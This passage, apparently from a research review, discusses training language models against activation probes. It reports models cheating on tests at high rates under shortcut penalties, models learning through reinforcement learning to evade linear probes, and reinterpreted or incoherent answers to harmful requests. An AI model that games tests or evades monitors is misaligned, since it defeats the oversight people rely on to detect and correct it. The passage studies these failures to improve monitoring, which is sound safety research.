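At $\alpha=2$, the penalty that Wu and Tang call a discount turns every positive reward with an above-average shortcut score negative, because $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5 whenever $z$ is positive. At $\alpha=1$, positive rewards stay positive, and the model still cheated 84% of the time. Even at $\alpha=2$, the penalty left a quarter of the cheating in place, so it is a worse solution than protecting the tests, as Wu and Tang acknowledge.

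### Training that passes through the probe

In those three experiments, the probe only scored what a model had written. A developer can also backpropagate through the probe, so that training changes the weights in whatever way improves the activations' score. This is much stronger optimisation, because the activations can change without the text changing much.

In a mild version of this experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the same small model on toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity probability to the loss. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without this penalty and to 35% with it. On 100 prompts, a difference of three replies could easily be chance.

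*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal of what to improve. It started from two models that comply with harmful requests. If $z_k(h_t)$ is probe $k$'s score for harmfulness at word $t$, and $T$ is the number of words, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\,1+z_k(h_t)\big)+\beta L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes to the model's answers on harmless prompts. The probe term is zero once every score is −1 or lower, so the model gains nothing by going further. This sets a threshold instead of asking for a maximum. With several linear probes, the permitted activations form a convex region, like Gärdenfors's concepts.

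The threshold alone didn't help. When the probes stayed fixed, their loss fell to zero, but a separate 0-to-1 measure of harmful answers stayed above 0.40. The activations had crossed the probes' boundaries, but the behaviour had largely remained. When the researchers also updated the probes after every change to the model, using its current activations for the same labelled texts, harmful answers decreased substantially and general abilities stayed close to their original level.

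But the models didn't learn what people would consider a good response. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. They often reinterpreted the request as a harmless one, and one model answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses were disrupted text. The probes specified only what to avoid, so the models could satisfy them in many ways.

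The same method worked better for honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty, then tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, and the answers stayed coherent. They chose the best version of each model using the same 100 questions they scored it on, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

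Fixed probes worked for Prasad and colleagues, probably because they ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new answer. The model in training could therefore change its score only by writing something different. Fixed probes still aren't safe in general, since even a search over text can find a probe's mistakes. Wehner and Fritz cite a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner in which reinforcement learning taught models to evade linear probes. Prasad and colleagues accept that with more optimisation, a model might learn to evade theirs too.

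### Whether the concept stays readable

Training against a probe has so far mostly not hidden the concept, though many researchers worry that it will. After training with updated probes, new linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, the figures were 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before.

In the toxicity experiment, new probes reached 0.93 after training on one probe's choices but only 0.77 after training on the text classifier's. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps distinguishing toxic from non-toxic text because it learns to prefer answers by their probe scores. This is plausible, but one noisy run isn't enough to establish it. They also couldn't tell whether the model had stopped representing its replies as toxic or had only stopped writing toxic replies.

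A concept can stay readable even after a particular direction for it stops working. Ten toxicity probes trained on different examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees, so one model can have many usable directions for toxicity. Refitting a probe finds one that works after training, but it requires new activations for examples with reliable labels.

Wu and Tang found much more stability. They extracted directions for shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness from two small models, before and after 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between the earlier and later directions was at least 0.99 for all three concepts. This held even for models that had learned to cheat, so a direction found before training could still be used to monitor them. But those models hadn't been trained against any of the directions, which leaves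 open how far the directions would move if training targeted them.
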